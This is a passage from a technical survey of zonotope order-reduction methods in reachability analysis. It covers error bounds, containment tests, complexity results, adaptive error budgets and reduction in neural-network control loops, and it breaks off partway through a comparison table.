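In the running example, absorption uses (0,1) = 0.25 · (4,4) − 0.2 · (5,0). The gap in the direction u = (u₁,u₂) is |u₁ + u₂| + |u₁| − |u₂|. Among unit vectors, it is largest along the x-axis, where it equals 2, the Hausdorff distance found earlier.

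If the program absorbs several generators into the same basis, their gaps add. The program divides the later coefficients by 1 + |rᵢ|, but the basis vector tᵢ has grown by the same factor, so the product does not change. The result therefore depends on which generators the program absorbs, but not on the order in which it absorbs them.

Let κ be the condition number of the matrix formed by the frame vectors, scaled to length 1. This is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each surplus generator g adds at most κ‖g‖ to the gap in any unit direction. Boxing and PCA use perpendicular frames, which have κ = 1, so each surplus generator adds at most its own length, however badly the frame fits.

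The error has no such limit when the basis is skewed. The basis (4,4), (5,0) has condition number κ ≈ 2.4. The nearly parallel basis (1,0), (1,0.01) has κ ≈ 200, and absorbing (0,1) into it increases the horizontal half-width by 200. A relative bound is more informative when the basis vectors are long. If the generator's coefficients in the basis are at most r in absolute value, absorbing it lengthens each basis vector by a factor of at most 1 + r, so the new set fits inside the old one enlarged by a factor of 1 + r. A basis with the largest possible determinant keeps r at or below 1, so one absorption at most doubles the set's extent in any direction.

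### What a PCA frame guarantees

These distance bounds give no reason to prefer PCA to the coordinate axes, since κ = 1 for both. The argument for PCA is about volume, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) state part of it as a lemma in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*.

They study systems whose matrices are unknown. The program has only noisy measurements, from which it computes a set of matrices that contains every one consistent with the data. Each step multiplies the reachable set by this whole set of matrices. If the matrix set has γ generators, the number of generators of the reachable set grows by a factor of about 1 + γ per step, so the growth is exponential instead of linear. To reduce the list, Xie and Alanwar rotate the state coordinates, keep the longest generators, box the rest and rotate back. (They call this Girard's reduction, but they select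 by Euclidean length, as Combastel did.)

Suppose there are m surplus generators, and let S be the product of their generator matrix with its transpose. In a frame with perpendicular unit axes, each half-width sᵢ of the box is a sum of m absolute values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √m times the square root of the corresponding sum of squares. That sum of squares is the i-th diagonal entry dᵢ of S, written in the new frame. Hence

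volume of the box = 2ⁿ · s₁ · … · sₙ ≤ (2√m)ⁿ · √(d₁ · … · dₙ).

By the Hadamard inequality, the product d₁ · … · dₙ is smallest in the PCA frame of the surplus, where it equals det S, so this frame minimises the right-hand side.

The PCA frame does not necessarily minimise the volume of the box itself. For the surplus (5,0), (0,1), (1,−1), turning the box from the coordinate axes to the PCA frame lowers the bound from 86.5 to 85.7 but raises the actual area from 48 to 52.6. The lemma also covers only the box. The volume of the whole reduced zonotope depends on the kept generators too, and Xie and Alanwar note that the lemma does not imply a general ordering of the total volumes. Their remark that applying the method is "never harmful" is therefore true of the enclosure's validity but not of its tightness. They expect little gain when the eigenvalues of S are nearly equal, as they are for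 a nearly round zonotope.

The lemma can be used to bound the error for reductions to order 1, where the surplus is the whole zonotope and m = p. The zonotope's volume is 2ⁿ times a sum of absolute determinants. This sum is at least the square root of the sum of the squared determinants, which is √(det S) by the Cauchy–Binet formula. The zonotope's volume is therefore at least 2ⁿ√(det S), while the PCA box's volume is at most (√p)ⁿ · 2ⁿ√(det S). So the n-th root of the volume ratio satisfies R ≤ √p.

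The interval hull has no such limit. For the generators (1,1) and (1,1.001), R is about 63, and it grows without bound as the two become parallel. The √p limit is loose, however. For 36 generators in six dimensions it is 6, while the highest R that Kopetzki and colleagues measured for PCA in that case was 1.65.

The experimental evidence in the 2026 paper is more striking than the lemma. In a five-dimensional example, direct boxing after one step gave a volume of 1,438, while boxing in a rotated frame gave 5.88, a ratio of about 244, or a factor of 3 per dimension. The example uses a fixed rotation that need not be the PCA frame, so it shows how much a good frame can reduce the volume but does not show that PCA finds one.

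The source of the gain is also unusual, because the large loss must come from boxing the generators of the initial set and the control input rather than those that the uncertain matrices add. Each generator of the matrix set maps any state to a multiple of one of the noise generators, so the many added generators are parallel to the few noise generators, and a program could merge them without error. In the example the noise generators lie along the axes, so even direct boxing encloses these additions exactly.

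Xie and Alanwar also search for the best rotation directly. One algorithm turns the frame in one coordinate plane at a time and keeps a turn only if it reduces the final volume. Another follows the gradient of the volume. Both recompute the reachable set and its volume for many candidate frames, so they also propose two heuristics, based on the structure of the noise, that need less computation. Intersecting the rotated and unrotated enclosures gives a tighter set, but the intersection is in general only a constrained zonotope.

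The methods differ considerably in how much of their reputation rests on proof:

| Method | Proved for one reduction | Known only from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing (Combastel, Girard) | The exact gap; no loss along the axes; each surplus generator adds at most its length | How much volume it usually adds |
| PCA | The same in the rotated frame; R ≤ √p at order 1 | That it usually beats the axis-aligned box |
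| Absorption | The exact gap; each absorbed generator adds at most κ times its length | How good a basis the pivot rule finds |
| Althoff's full search | The smallest parallelotope along generator directions; in the plane, the smallest of all | How close it comes to the optimum in higher dimensions |
| Line clustering | Containment | Its tightness, including the rare failures |
| Volume optimisation | Containment, if the solver meets the constraints | How close the solver comes to the smallest parallelotope |

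### A linear test for containment

All these methods fix the form of the replacement in advance. An optimiser could instead choose every generator of the reduced zonotope, but it would need a constraint that guarantees containment. In *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, Sadraddini and Tedrake use the sufficient condition introduced earlier, which requires that G = HΓ and that the absolute values of the entries in each row of Γ sum to at most 1, where G and H are the generator matrices of Z and Ẑ.

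The condition guarantees containment because any point of Z has the form Gβ, with all coefficients between −1 and 1, and Gβ = H(Γβ). Each entry of Γβ is at most the corresponding row sum in absolute value, so Γβ is a valid list of coefficients for Ẑ. The search for Γ is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. If the centres differ, the program also writes their difference as a combination of the columns of H and includes those coefficients in the row sums.

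Containment can hold even when this condition fails. The condition requires a single linear rule that converts the coefficients of every point, while containment only requires that each point have some valid coefficients. When Ẑ is a parallelotope, each point has exactly one set of coefficients, so the rule is always linear and the test is exact. Otherwise the test can fail on a contained set. Sadraddini and Tedrake found a three-dimensional example, a zonotope with three generators inside one with five, where the test succeeds only after the inner zonotope shrinks by 0.85%. They found no such example in two dimensions.

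To see how often this matters, Sadraddini and Tedrake generated over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with at most 12 generators each. For each pair, they computed how far the inner zonotope could grow before it left the outer one, and how far before the test failed. The two factors differed by less than 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never by more than 10%, though the difference tended to rise slightly with dimension. The experiment was limited to such small sets because computing the first factor exactly requires checking up to 2¹² = 4,096 candidate corners.

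In *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) later proved a limit on the test's error. They treat the test as an estimate of the factor by which the outer zonotope must grow to contain the inner one. According to *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, this estimate can be too large by at most a factor proportional to the square root of the number of generators. For 2,000 generators, that square root is about 45. The theorem therefore allows errors far larger than any in the random tests, but those tests cover only small sets.

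Every reduction described so far passes the linear test by construction, because the program already knows how to express each surplus generator in the new ones. An optimiser restricted to the test can therefore do at least as well as all of them, provided that it finds the best solution. Sadraddini and Tedrake set up the search as follows:

minimise δ subject to G = HΓ₀ and H = GΓ₁ + Δ.

The absolute values in each row sum to at most 1 in Γ₀ and Γ₁, and to at most δ in Δ. The first equation guarantees that Ẑ contains Z, and the second that Ẑ lies inside the Minkowski sum of Z and a box of half-width δ. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, the Hausdorff distance between Z and Ẑ is therefore at most δ. The Euclidean distance can be up to √n times larger.

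The optimum is still not guaranteed to be the best reduction. Both equations rely on the sufficient test, so they may exclude a better zonotope or overstate its distance. The product HΓ₀ also contains two unknown matrices, which makes the problem non-convex. Sadraddini and Tedrake start from a random zonotope, enlarge it until it contains Z, and then improve it by a series of linear programs that change each entry of H by at most 0.1. The result depends on the start, for which they suggest using one of the simpler reductions. (In the inner approximations that Lützow and colleagues studied, the containment condition is H = GΓ, which is linear in both unknowns.)

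The larger obstacle is the size of the linear program that must be solved for each improvement. Reducing the six-state control loop from 2,000 generators to 60 would give the program 240,000 unknowns, which are the entries of Γ₀ and Γ₁ together.

The same approach can estimate the error of a given reduction. Holding H fixed makes the problem linear and gives an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance. Sampling support-function gaps in many directions gives a lower bound, because the sample may miss the worst direction.

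### Why exact answers are hard

A zonotope contains another exactly when its support function is at least as large in every direction. For sets centred at the origin, this means |u·h₁| + … + |u·h_q| ≥ |u·g₁| + … + |u·gₚ| for every u, where the hᵢ are the q generators of the outer zonotope and the gᵢ are the p generators of the inner one. A program can disprove containment by finding one direction that violates this inequality, but to prove containment it must show that no direction does.

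Kulmburg and Althoff proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (2021) that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check because a linear program can decide whether a given point lies outside a zonotope, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Their proof shows that the problem is hard even if the inner zonotope is a cube. The question then becomes how large a cube fits inside a zonotope. Kulmburg and Althoff start from a problem already known to be NP-hard, finding the corner of a parallelotope with the largest sum of absolute coordinates. Geometric duality turns this maximum into the size of the largest cube inside another polytope. They then build a zonotope in one more dimension that has this polytope as a slice, so finding the largest cube in the zonotope would also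 solve the original problem. (Their introduction describes the linear test as necessary but not sufficient, when it is the reverse.)

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the dimension n or the number of generators of either zonotope is fixed, though the exponent can still be large. For fixed n, a direct approach checks each facet of the outer zonotope, and the number of facets can grow like the (n − 1)-th power of that zonotope's number of generators.

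This dependence on dimension is probably unavoidable, because checking containment is equivalent to a hard problem about neural networks. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the difference between two support functions is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input u. The network gives a positive output for some u exactly when containment fails. Froese and colleagues noted this equivalence in *Open Problem: Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Zonotope Problems* (2025) and asked whether an algorithm could confine the exponential part of the running time to a factor that depends only on the dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026) proves that the network problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, which rules out such an algorithm under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

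Dyer, Gritzmann and Hufnagel proved in 1998 that computing the volume of a zonotope exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. An exact formula that is much faster to evaluate than the long sum of determinants is therefore unlikely to exist.

We therefore cannot expect a program to certify how close a reduction is to the best one in high dimensions, or to score candidates by their exact volume at every step. The reductions are still sound, because each method guarantees containment by construction.

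### What any method could achieve

Some zonotopes cannot be reduced to order 1 accurately, even with unlimited computing time. As the random tests showed, a zonotope with many generators can be nearly a ball. The best parallelotope around a ball is a cube, which is much larger than the ball in high dimensions. The cube's R grows like √(2n/(πe)), or about 0.48√n, and reaches 5.0 in 100 dimensions.

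A guarantee of the same size does exist. It requires a linear change of coordinates, named Lewis position, in which the transformed generators v₁, …, vₚ satisfy

Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ/‖vᵢ‖ = I.

*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* uses an approximate Lewis position, computable in polynomial time, as the first step of a containment algorithm. In exact Lewis position, taking the trace of both sides of the defining equation shows that the lengths ‖vᵢ‖ add up to n. For a unit vector u, each |u·vᵢ| is at least (u·vᵢ)²/‖vᵢ‖, and these lower bounds add up to 1, so the sum of the |u·vᵢ| is at least 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the same sum is at most √n. The transformed zonotope therefore extends between 1 and √n from its center in every direction.

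Its interval hull therefore has a volume of at most (2√n)ⁿ. The determinant argument used for PCA, applied to the rescaled generators, shows that the zonotope itself has a volume of at least 2ⁿ, so R ≤ √n. Mapping the box back to the original coordinates does not change R, so every full-dimensional zonotope has an enclosing parallelotope with R at most √n. No method can guarantee an R below about 0.48√n. The √n bound does not grow with the number of generators, unlike the PCA bound √p.

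Higher orders allow much more. The support function of a centred zonotope is ‖Gᵀu‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries of Gᵀu. Talagrand proved in 1990 that a much shorter list of generators can reproduce this function in all directions at once. For a relative error of ε, the list needs a number of generators proportional to about n log n/ε², however long the original list was. Cohen and Peng gave an efficient construction in 2015:

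1. Compute the Lewis weight of each generator, which is its length ‖vᵢ‖ in Lewis position.
2. Draw N generators at random, each with probability ‖vᵢ‖/n per draw.
3. Multiply each drawn generator by n/(N‖vᵢ‖), so that the expected support function equals the original one.

The weight also bounds a generator's share of the zonotope's extent, which is at most ‖vᵢ‖ in any direction. Changing a state's units does not affect this bound, but it can change Combastel's and Girard's rankings of the generators.

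The sampled zonotope can be too small by a factor of 1 − ε in some directions, so it is not yet a valid reduction. Dividing all its generators by 1 − ε restores containment and leaves the result at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as large as the original in every direction. With ε = 0.1, R is at most about 1.22. The guarantee holds only with high probability, since an unlucky draw can miss an important direction. A program could remove this uncertainty by using the linear test to find a scaling that provably restores containment.

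A constant error does not require the logarithmic factor in the number of generators. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* reports a recent proof by Reis and Rothvoss that approximations exist with a number of generators proportional to n, although the construction does not run in polynomial time. A reduction to some fixed order can therefore keep R below the same constant in every dimension.

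Boxing, PCA and absorption cannot do this. If a nearly round zonotope has very many generators of similar length, the few kept ones contribute almost nothing, and the result is essentially a parallelotope around a ball. Its R is again at least about 0.48√n, at any fixed order, because these methods force all the surplus generators into n directions.

This advantage matters less at the sizes common in verification. For 60 generators in six dimensions, the formula n log n/ε² gives ε ≈ 0.42 even if the unknown constant is 1. The rescaled zonotope then has a guaranteed R of about 2.5, no better than the √6 ≈ 2.45 that boxing in Lewis position guarantees with only six generators. None of the reductions that Kopetzki and colleagues or Balakhnov and colleagues compared, including the six from CORA, samples generators by Lewis weight. The 2026 containment paper describes using the technique in approximate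 containment algorithms, where it replaces a bound that grows with the number of generators with one that depends on the dimension.

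## How often to reduce, and to what order

A reachability analysis may reduce its zonotope at each of several thousand steps. The dynamics carry the error from each reduction into all later steps, so the final error depends on the system as well as the reduction method. It also depends on when the program reduces the zonotope and how many generators it keeps, both of which users traditionally choose by hand.

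### How the errors add up

Let eₖ be the Hausdorff distance between the computed set after k steps and the set that the program would have computed without any reduction. Suppose that the system matrix lengthens no vector by more than a factor of λ, and that each reduction adds an error of at most ε. Multiplying both sets by the matrix increases their distance to at most λeₖ. Adding the same disturbance set to both does not increase it further, and the reduction then adds at most ε:

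eₖ₊₁ ≤ λeₖ + ε.

Starting from e₀ = 0, the error after T steps is at most

ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)).

For λ = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the error stays below 10ε however long the analysis runs. For λ = 1, the bound is Tε. For λ = 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is ε(1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1,164ε.

The first ten of the 50 reductions account for 62% of the bound when λ = 1.1, while the last ten account for 65% when λ = 0.9. A growing system therefore needs a long list of generators early on, and a shrinking one needs it shortly before the set comes close to the unsafe states.

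Using a single factor λ can make the bound far too large. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, so without disturbances every state tends to zero, but a single step can lengthen a vector by a factor of 2.12. With λ = 2.12, the bound after 50 steps exceeds 10¹⁶ε. Replacing each λʲ with the largest factor by which j steps together can lengthen a vector lowers the bound to about 9.2ε.

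Assuming that ε is constant is a more serious weakness. For the rotating square, λ = 1, so the bound grows only linearly, but boxing at every step makes the half-width grow exponentially. Boxing a square of half-width r that stands on a corner adds a Hausdorff distance of r, so ε grows with the set. The bound is useful only if the program keeps ε small.

### Caps and batches

The most common rule sets a cap on the order, and the program reduces the zonotope whenever it exceeds the cap. For a system with six states and a cap of order 10, the zonotope can have at most 60 generators. If each step adds six more, each reduction replaces 12 generators with the six generators of a box that encloses them. The cap limits the memory and the time per step, but it does not control ε, so the error can be of any size.

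Alternatively, the program can let generators accumulate and reduce them in batches, as in the "flush when full" strategy that Kühn devised. The rotating square with its disturbances shows what this costs. If the program boxes the whole set every k steps, the results after 12 steps are:

| k | Reductions | Longest list | Generators multiplied in all 12 steps | Final half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
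| 1 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 60 | 2.45 |
| 12 | 1 | 26 | 156 | 2.45 |

The interval hull of the exact set also has half-width 2.45. Memory and time rise steadily with k, but the error does not fall steadily. Four reductions give a worse result than six because the box from the previous reduction is tilted relative to the axes after three steps but lines up with them again after two.

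Few systems turn by such convenient angles, but a memory limit has a similar effect on any system. Suppose the list has room for 20 blocks, each holding the generators from one step, and every generator shrinks to 0.9 times its length at each step. Boxing a new block adds an error of c, and boxing one that is j steps old adds 0.9ʲc. For simplicity, assume that boxing an old box again adds no error.

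If the program reduces at every step, it only has to go from 20 blocks to 19. It keeps the 18 newest blocks and puts everything older into the box, so the total error is 0.9¹⁸c/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.5c. If it reduces every ten steps, it must cut to ten blocks to make room for the next ten steps, so it keeps only the nine newest and the error is 0.9⁹c/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.9c. This error takes nine steps to shrink to 1.5c, and the next reduction raises it to 3.9c again.

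With a tenth as many reductions, the largest error is more than twice as large, because each reduction has to discard generators that are still long. In return, the generator list is about a quarter shorter on average, which speeds up the other operations. In practice, boxing an old box again often adds error, as with the rotating square, which favours reducing in batches. Which effect is stronger depends on the system.

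Frequent reduction doesn't always save time either. Althoff and Frehse (2016), in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, computed the effect of wind disturbances on a helicopter model with 28 states over 1,000 steps. Without reduction, the zonotope reached an order of about 1,000 and the computation took 0.17 seconds. Reducing to order 10 took 0.26 seconds, and reducing to order 160 took 1.71 seconds. Their program adds up the disturbances without multiplying the accumulated list of generators by the system matrix, so a long list mainly takes up memory, while each reduction has to sort the list.

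### Letting the error decide the order

With an error budget, the user sets the largest acceptable error instead of a cap on the number of generators. The program reduces the zonotope only as far as this budget allows, so the number of generators varies from step to step.

A program can choose the order from a bound on the error. In the running example, it sorts the five generators by Girard's score, lowest first, and moves them into the surplus one at a time. The Hausdorff distance is at most twice the sum of the surplus scores. With a limit of 3, the program can box (5,0), (0,1) and (1,−1), which gives a bound of 2. Adding (2,3) would raise the bound to 6, so the program stops with four generators in the reduced zonotope.

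Researchers in Munich developed this idea into methods that choose all the settings. In *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020), Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff describe a program that tunes the time step and zonotope order as it runs, based on an accuracy the user specifies. In a later paper, Wetzlinger and colleagues describe the error bounds in their earlier tuning work as non-rigorous, so the requested accuracy was not guaranteed.

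*Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) extended the tuning to nonlinear systems, where the wrapping effect makes good settings especially hard to find by hand. The longer *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems* (2022) controls each reduction by limiting the Hausdorff distance between the original and reduced sets.

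Such a limit makes ε in the recursion known, but it does not remove λ. As Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues note, no algorithm for nonlinear systems avoids the wrapping effect, so each reduction's error still passes through the later steps. To keep the total error below 0.1 after 50 steps, each reduction can add at most 0.01 if λ = 0.9, but only about 0.00009 if λ = 1.1. In a nonlinear system, a larger set also has a larger linearisation error, which raises the effective λ.

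### A guaranteed budget for linear systems

For linear systems with a constant matrix, the program can remove λ from the recursion. In their 2022 paper on fully automated verification, Wetzlinger and colleagues use the separation that Le Guernic and colleagues introduced, so the program never multiplies the accumulated effect of the inputs by the system matrix. The program reduces only this part of the set, so any error in it stays the same size.

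Their Proposition 4 states the resulting bound. If eₖ now bounds the accumulated reduction error, then

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ + ‖Σ|g|‖₂,

where the sum runs over the surplus generators of the current step. The added term is the corner bound for a single reduction. Fifty reductions of size ε thus add at most 50ε, even for a system with λ = 1.1, where the ordinary recursion gives 1,164ε.

For λ = 0.9 the comparison is less favourable, 50ε against 10ε, because old errors no longer shrink. But the blocks a stable system adds get smaller with every step, so later reductions need not add much error. In an unstable system the new blocks grow, and the program has to keep more of them to stay within the same ε.

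The corner bound is rigorous but often loose, as in the running example, so the program may keep more generators than it needs for the requested accuracy.

The budget has to cover the errors from approximating continuous time as well as those from reduction. Let ε_max be the largest total error that the user accepts, t_end the length of the analysis and ζ the share reserved for reduction. By time t, the reductions may have used at most

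ζ · ε_max · t/t_end.

For example, suppose the analysis covers 10 seconds, with ε_max = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2. The reduction budget then grows by 0.002 per second. If the program has used 0.005 after 4 seconds and its next step ends at 4.5 seconds, it may use another 0.009 − 0.005 = 0.004. It tries order 1, then order 2 and so on, until the bound fits. Any unused budget remains available for later steps.

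The program also avoids counting the same error twice. The inputs' effect over one time step is a series whose first term is the input set multiplied by the step length. The bound on the time-discretisation error already includes the error from boxing all the other terms, so the program boxes them immediately. Only the generators from the first term go through the order search.

Choosing ζ is a compromise. A larger share for reduction lets the program box more generators, but leaves less for discretisation. The program then has to take smaller steps, and each step adds generators. Wetzlinger and colleagues estimate the order without reduction as

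(N + 1) · ρ_U/(1 − ζ),

where N is the number of steps for ζ = 0 and ρ_U is the order of the input set. With 199 steps and an input set of order 1, the estimate is 200 for ζ = 0 and 400 for ζ = 0.5. The program then estimates how much of this order it could remove. It sorts the input blocks by the size of their boxes and counts how many of the smallest fit into the reduction budget. It does this for many values of ζ and picks the one that leaves the lowest order.

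Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes for every positive ε_max. Halving a time step halves its error budget but divides its accumulating discretisation error by about four, so a small enough step always fits. Reduction cannot prevent the algorithm from finishing, because the program can skip it without adding error. Finer steps can therefore achieve any desired precision, which an analysis with a fixed cap cannot guarantee. The proof depends on the separation, because the discretisation error would no longer fall fast enough if the program multiplied the accumulated set by the matrix at each step.

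### Refining until the specification is decided

A known error bound also makes it possible to prove that a system is unsafe. If the computed set extends at most ε_max beyond the exact one, shrinking it by that distance gives an inner approximation, which contains only states that the system can really reach. The verification algorithm uses both sets:

1. Estimate a first value of ε_max from simulations.
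2. Compute the outer and inner approximations.
3. If the outer approximation meets the specification, report that the system is safe. If the inner approximation violates it, report that the system is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, reduce ε_max to between 10% and 90% of its old value, depending on the estimated distances to the safe and unsafe sets, and return to step 2.

A more accurate computation need not take much longer. For an electrical circuit with two states, computing the set took 0.26 seconds with an error bound of 0.04, 0.41 seconds with 0.02, and 0.55 seconds with 0.01.

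Wetzlinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten problems from ARCH, a competition for verification tools. It gave the correct answer for all ten, proving eight systems safe and two unsafe, and never needed more than four rounds. The table compares its times in seconds with those of three tools that experts had tuned by hand:

| Problem | States | Safe? | Automated (rounds) | CORA | JuliaReach | SpaceEx |
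|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equation, coarse grid | 125 | Yes | 2.2 (2) | 2.2 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| Heat equation, fine grid | 1,000 | Yes | 59 (1) | 9.3 | 32 | – |
| Clamped beam | 200 | Yes | 144 (2) | 30 | 12 | 319 |
| Eight-storey building | 48 | Yes | 2.1 (1) | 3.3 | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Space station module | 270 | Yes | 75 (2) | 59 | 10 | 49 |
| Space station module, stricter limits | 270 | No | 191 (3) | 38 | 10 | 48 |

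On the safe problems, CORA was up to six times faster than the automated method and JuliaReach up to about 180 times faster, so the paper's description of the method as not significantly slower than the hand-tuned tools is fair for SpaceEx but not for these two. The times for the other tools come from the competition report and leave out the experts' work in choosing the settings. In the unsafe cases, the other tools only had to fail to prove safety, which is much easier than proving that the system is unsafe. The effect of the choice of order can't be isolated from any of these times, because the algorithm also tunes the time step.

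A harder test involved a car following a planned path among six other vehicles. The road boundary consisted of 460 polytopes, and the other vehicles were represented by 170 unsafe sets that changed over time. The algorithm proved the plan safe in 64 seconds after refining the error bound twice. It could not have proved an unsafe plan unsafe, because the states that describe the planned path have no uncertainty. The reachable set is therefore flat in those directions, and shrinking the outer approximation leaves an empty set.

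*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Reachability Analysis with Support Functions*, a follow-up paper by Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2023), uses upper and lower bounds on how far the reachable set extends in a given direction. When the unsafe region lies beyond a plane, the system is safe if the upper bound stays short of the plane and unsafe if the lower bound crosses it. A poster by Wetzlinger lists much shorter times for the ARCH problems than the 2022 paper did, with the clamped beam taking 0.27 seconds instead of 144 and the larger heat problem taking 2.2 seconds instead of 59. It also lists a time of 49 seconds for a beam model with 2,000 states.

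### Storing numbers instead of generators

Support functions can make many reductions unnecessary, because computing with them doesn't lengthen a list of generators. The extent of a Minkowski sum in a direction u is the sum of the two sets' extents in that direction. The extent of a set's image under a matrix M in direction u is the original set's extent in direction Mᵀu. But each direction needs its own computation, and approximating a whole set in n dimensions to within a distance δ can take a number of directions proportional to 1/δ^(n−1).

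Zonotopes are more efficient than support functions when the set must be evaluated in many directions. For the helicopter, evaluating the disturbances' effect in 1,568 directions took 12.27 seconds with support functions alone. When Althoff and Frehse instead computed a zonotope of order 40 and evaluated it in the same directions, the whole computation took 0.53 seconds. They therefore use zonotopes for the inputs and support functions for the initial set, which does not have to be a zonotope.

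This combination helps most when the system switches between different matrices at known times. With support functions alone, the program has to trace every direction back through all the earlier switches, so the running time grows with the square of the number of switches. A reduced zonotope can instead carry the accumulated effect of the inputs from one switch to the next.

Althoff and Frehse compared three methods on a voltage converter with four state variables. For 1,000 switches, support functions alone took 1,150 seconds. Using a separate zonotope for the inputs between each pair of switches cut this to 269 seconds, with nearly identical results. Carrying all the inputs in one zonotope of order 100 took 71.5 seconds but was less precise, and when they lowered the order too far, the computed voltage range diverged. Each switch multiplies the accumulated zonotope by a new matrix, so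 the errors from earlier reductions can grow.

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, June 2026) presents a program that takes the largest time steps with which it can still prove the given safety property, without using an error budget. It evaluates support functions only in the directions perpendicular to the boundaries of the safe region. If a step fails the safety check, the program halves it and tries again. After four steps in a row without a failure, it doubles the step size.

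Before this search, the program prepares a zonotope for each step size. It computes the zonotope for the smallest step directly, then builds each larger one by enclosing the previous set and its image one step later. Each enclosure at least doubles the number of generators, so ten of them multiply it by over 1,000. The program may still need to reduce the order here, but it does not have to do so at every step of the analysis.

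Bjørn and colleagues compared their method with two fixed-step algorithms on seven models with 8 to 578 states. On every model, their method was between 3.5 and about 140 times as fast as the better of the two. For a heat model with 200 states, it needed 28 steps and 0.18 seconds, while the faster fixed-step algorithm needed 20,000 steps and 4.7 seconds. For the largest model, it took 2.6 seconds instead of 123. By design, it can also prove every property that the same analysis could prove using the smallest step throughout.

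The experiments compare the method only with two fixed-step algorithms, so they don't show how it compares with error-budget algorithms. The method saves time by computing sets only as precisely as one safety property requires, so a new property needs a new analysis.

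## Reduction with a neural network in the loop

When the controller is a neural network, a program cannot keep its reductions out of the recursion, so every reduction affects the next control step. The generators also encode how the control depends on the state, in addition to the state's extent. If that dependence is lost, the computed set can grow while the real system settles.

### Bursts of generators in changing dimensions

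A disturbance adds the same few generators at every time step, whereas a network adds a large batch each time the controller reads the state and none while the controller holds its output. One benchmark in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) is a quadrotor with 12 states. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and sets three controls every 0.1 seconds.

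A sigmoid has no straight segment, so every sigmoid neuron needs a new generator, whereas a ReLU neuron needs one only if its input range crosses zero. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) enclose the curve in a parallelogram whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the input range. With this relaxation, the quadrotor's network adds 192 generators per control step. Over the benchmark's five seconds, it adds 9,600 generators, which amounts to a zonotope order of 800 for the 12 states.

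The set enters the network in 12 dimensions, passes through three hidden layers of 64 and leaves as three controls. A zonotope with 120 generators has order 10 in the state space, less than 2 in a hidden layer and 40 in the control space, so a fixed order allows a different number of generators at each stage. A box in a hidden layer has 64 generators, so replacing 64 or fewer generators with a box there adds error without reducing the total.

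### What state and control share

Take the loop x⁺ = x + u with the control u = −0.5x and the state x between −1 and 1. The state is β₁ and the control is −0.5β₁. Because both use the same coefficient, the next state is 0.5β₁, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

If the program stores only the two ranges, [−1, 1] for the state and [−0.5, 0.5] for the control, it has to allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a combination that the controller never produces. The next set is then [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed set grows by half at every step, even though the controller halves the state. After ten steps the true half-width is about 0.001 and the computed one is about 58.

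In the plane of state and control, the true set is a line segment with generator (1, −0.5). Bounding state and control separately turns it into a rectangle with generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The same loss of cancellation causes the wrapping effect, but here the lost cancellation is what the controller is designed to produce. For a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu and a controller that acts roughly like u = Kx, a state generator g becomes (g, Kg) in the joint set of state and control, and the plant maps it to (A + BK)g. If state and control are bounded separately, the next set has Ag and BKg as two independent generators, and BKg can only make the set larger.

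Trapiello and colleagues give an example with a small network and the plant x⁺ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, they enclose the sine by 0.45 + 0.42β₁ + 0.03β₄ and the network's output u by 0.1 + 0.2β₁ − 0.1β₂. Subtracting the second from the first reduces the β₁ term to 0.22β₁, so the next state lies between −0.10 and 0.80. If the control had independent coefficients, the range would be −0.50 to 1.20, almost twice as wide.

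### How each reduction treats a shared generator

A reduction can break the link even if the program has kept it until then. Suppose the joint set of the scalar loop has three generators:

- (1, −0.5), which state and control share;
- (0, 0.1), the error from the network's relaxations;
- (0.1, 0), a disturbance that acts on the state after the controller has read it.

The next state is the sum of the two coordinates, so its half-width is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows the effect of first reducing the joint set to two generators. The last column shows the result of repeating the reduction for ten control steps, with the same network error and disturbance each time.

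| Method | New generators | Half-width of state | Half-width of control | Half-width of next state | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | – | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
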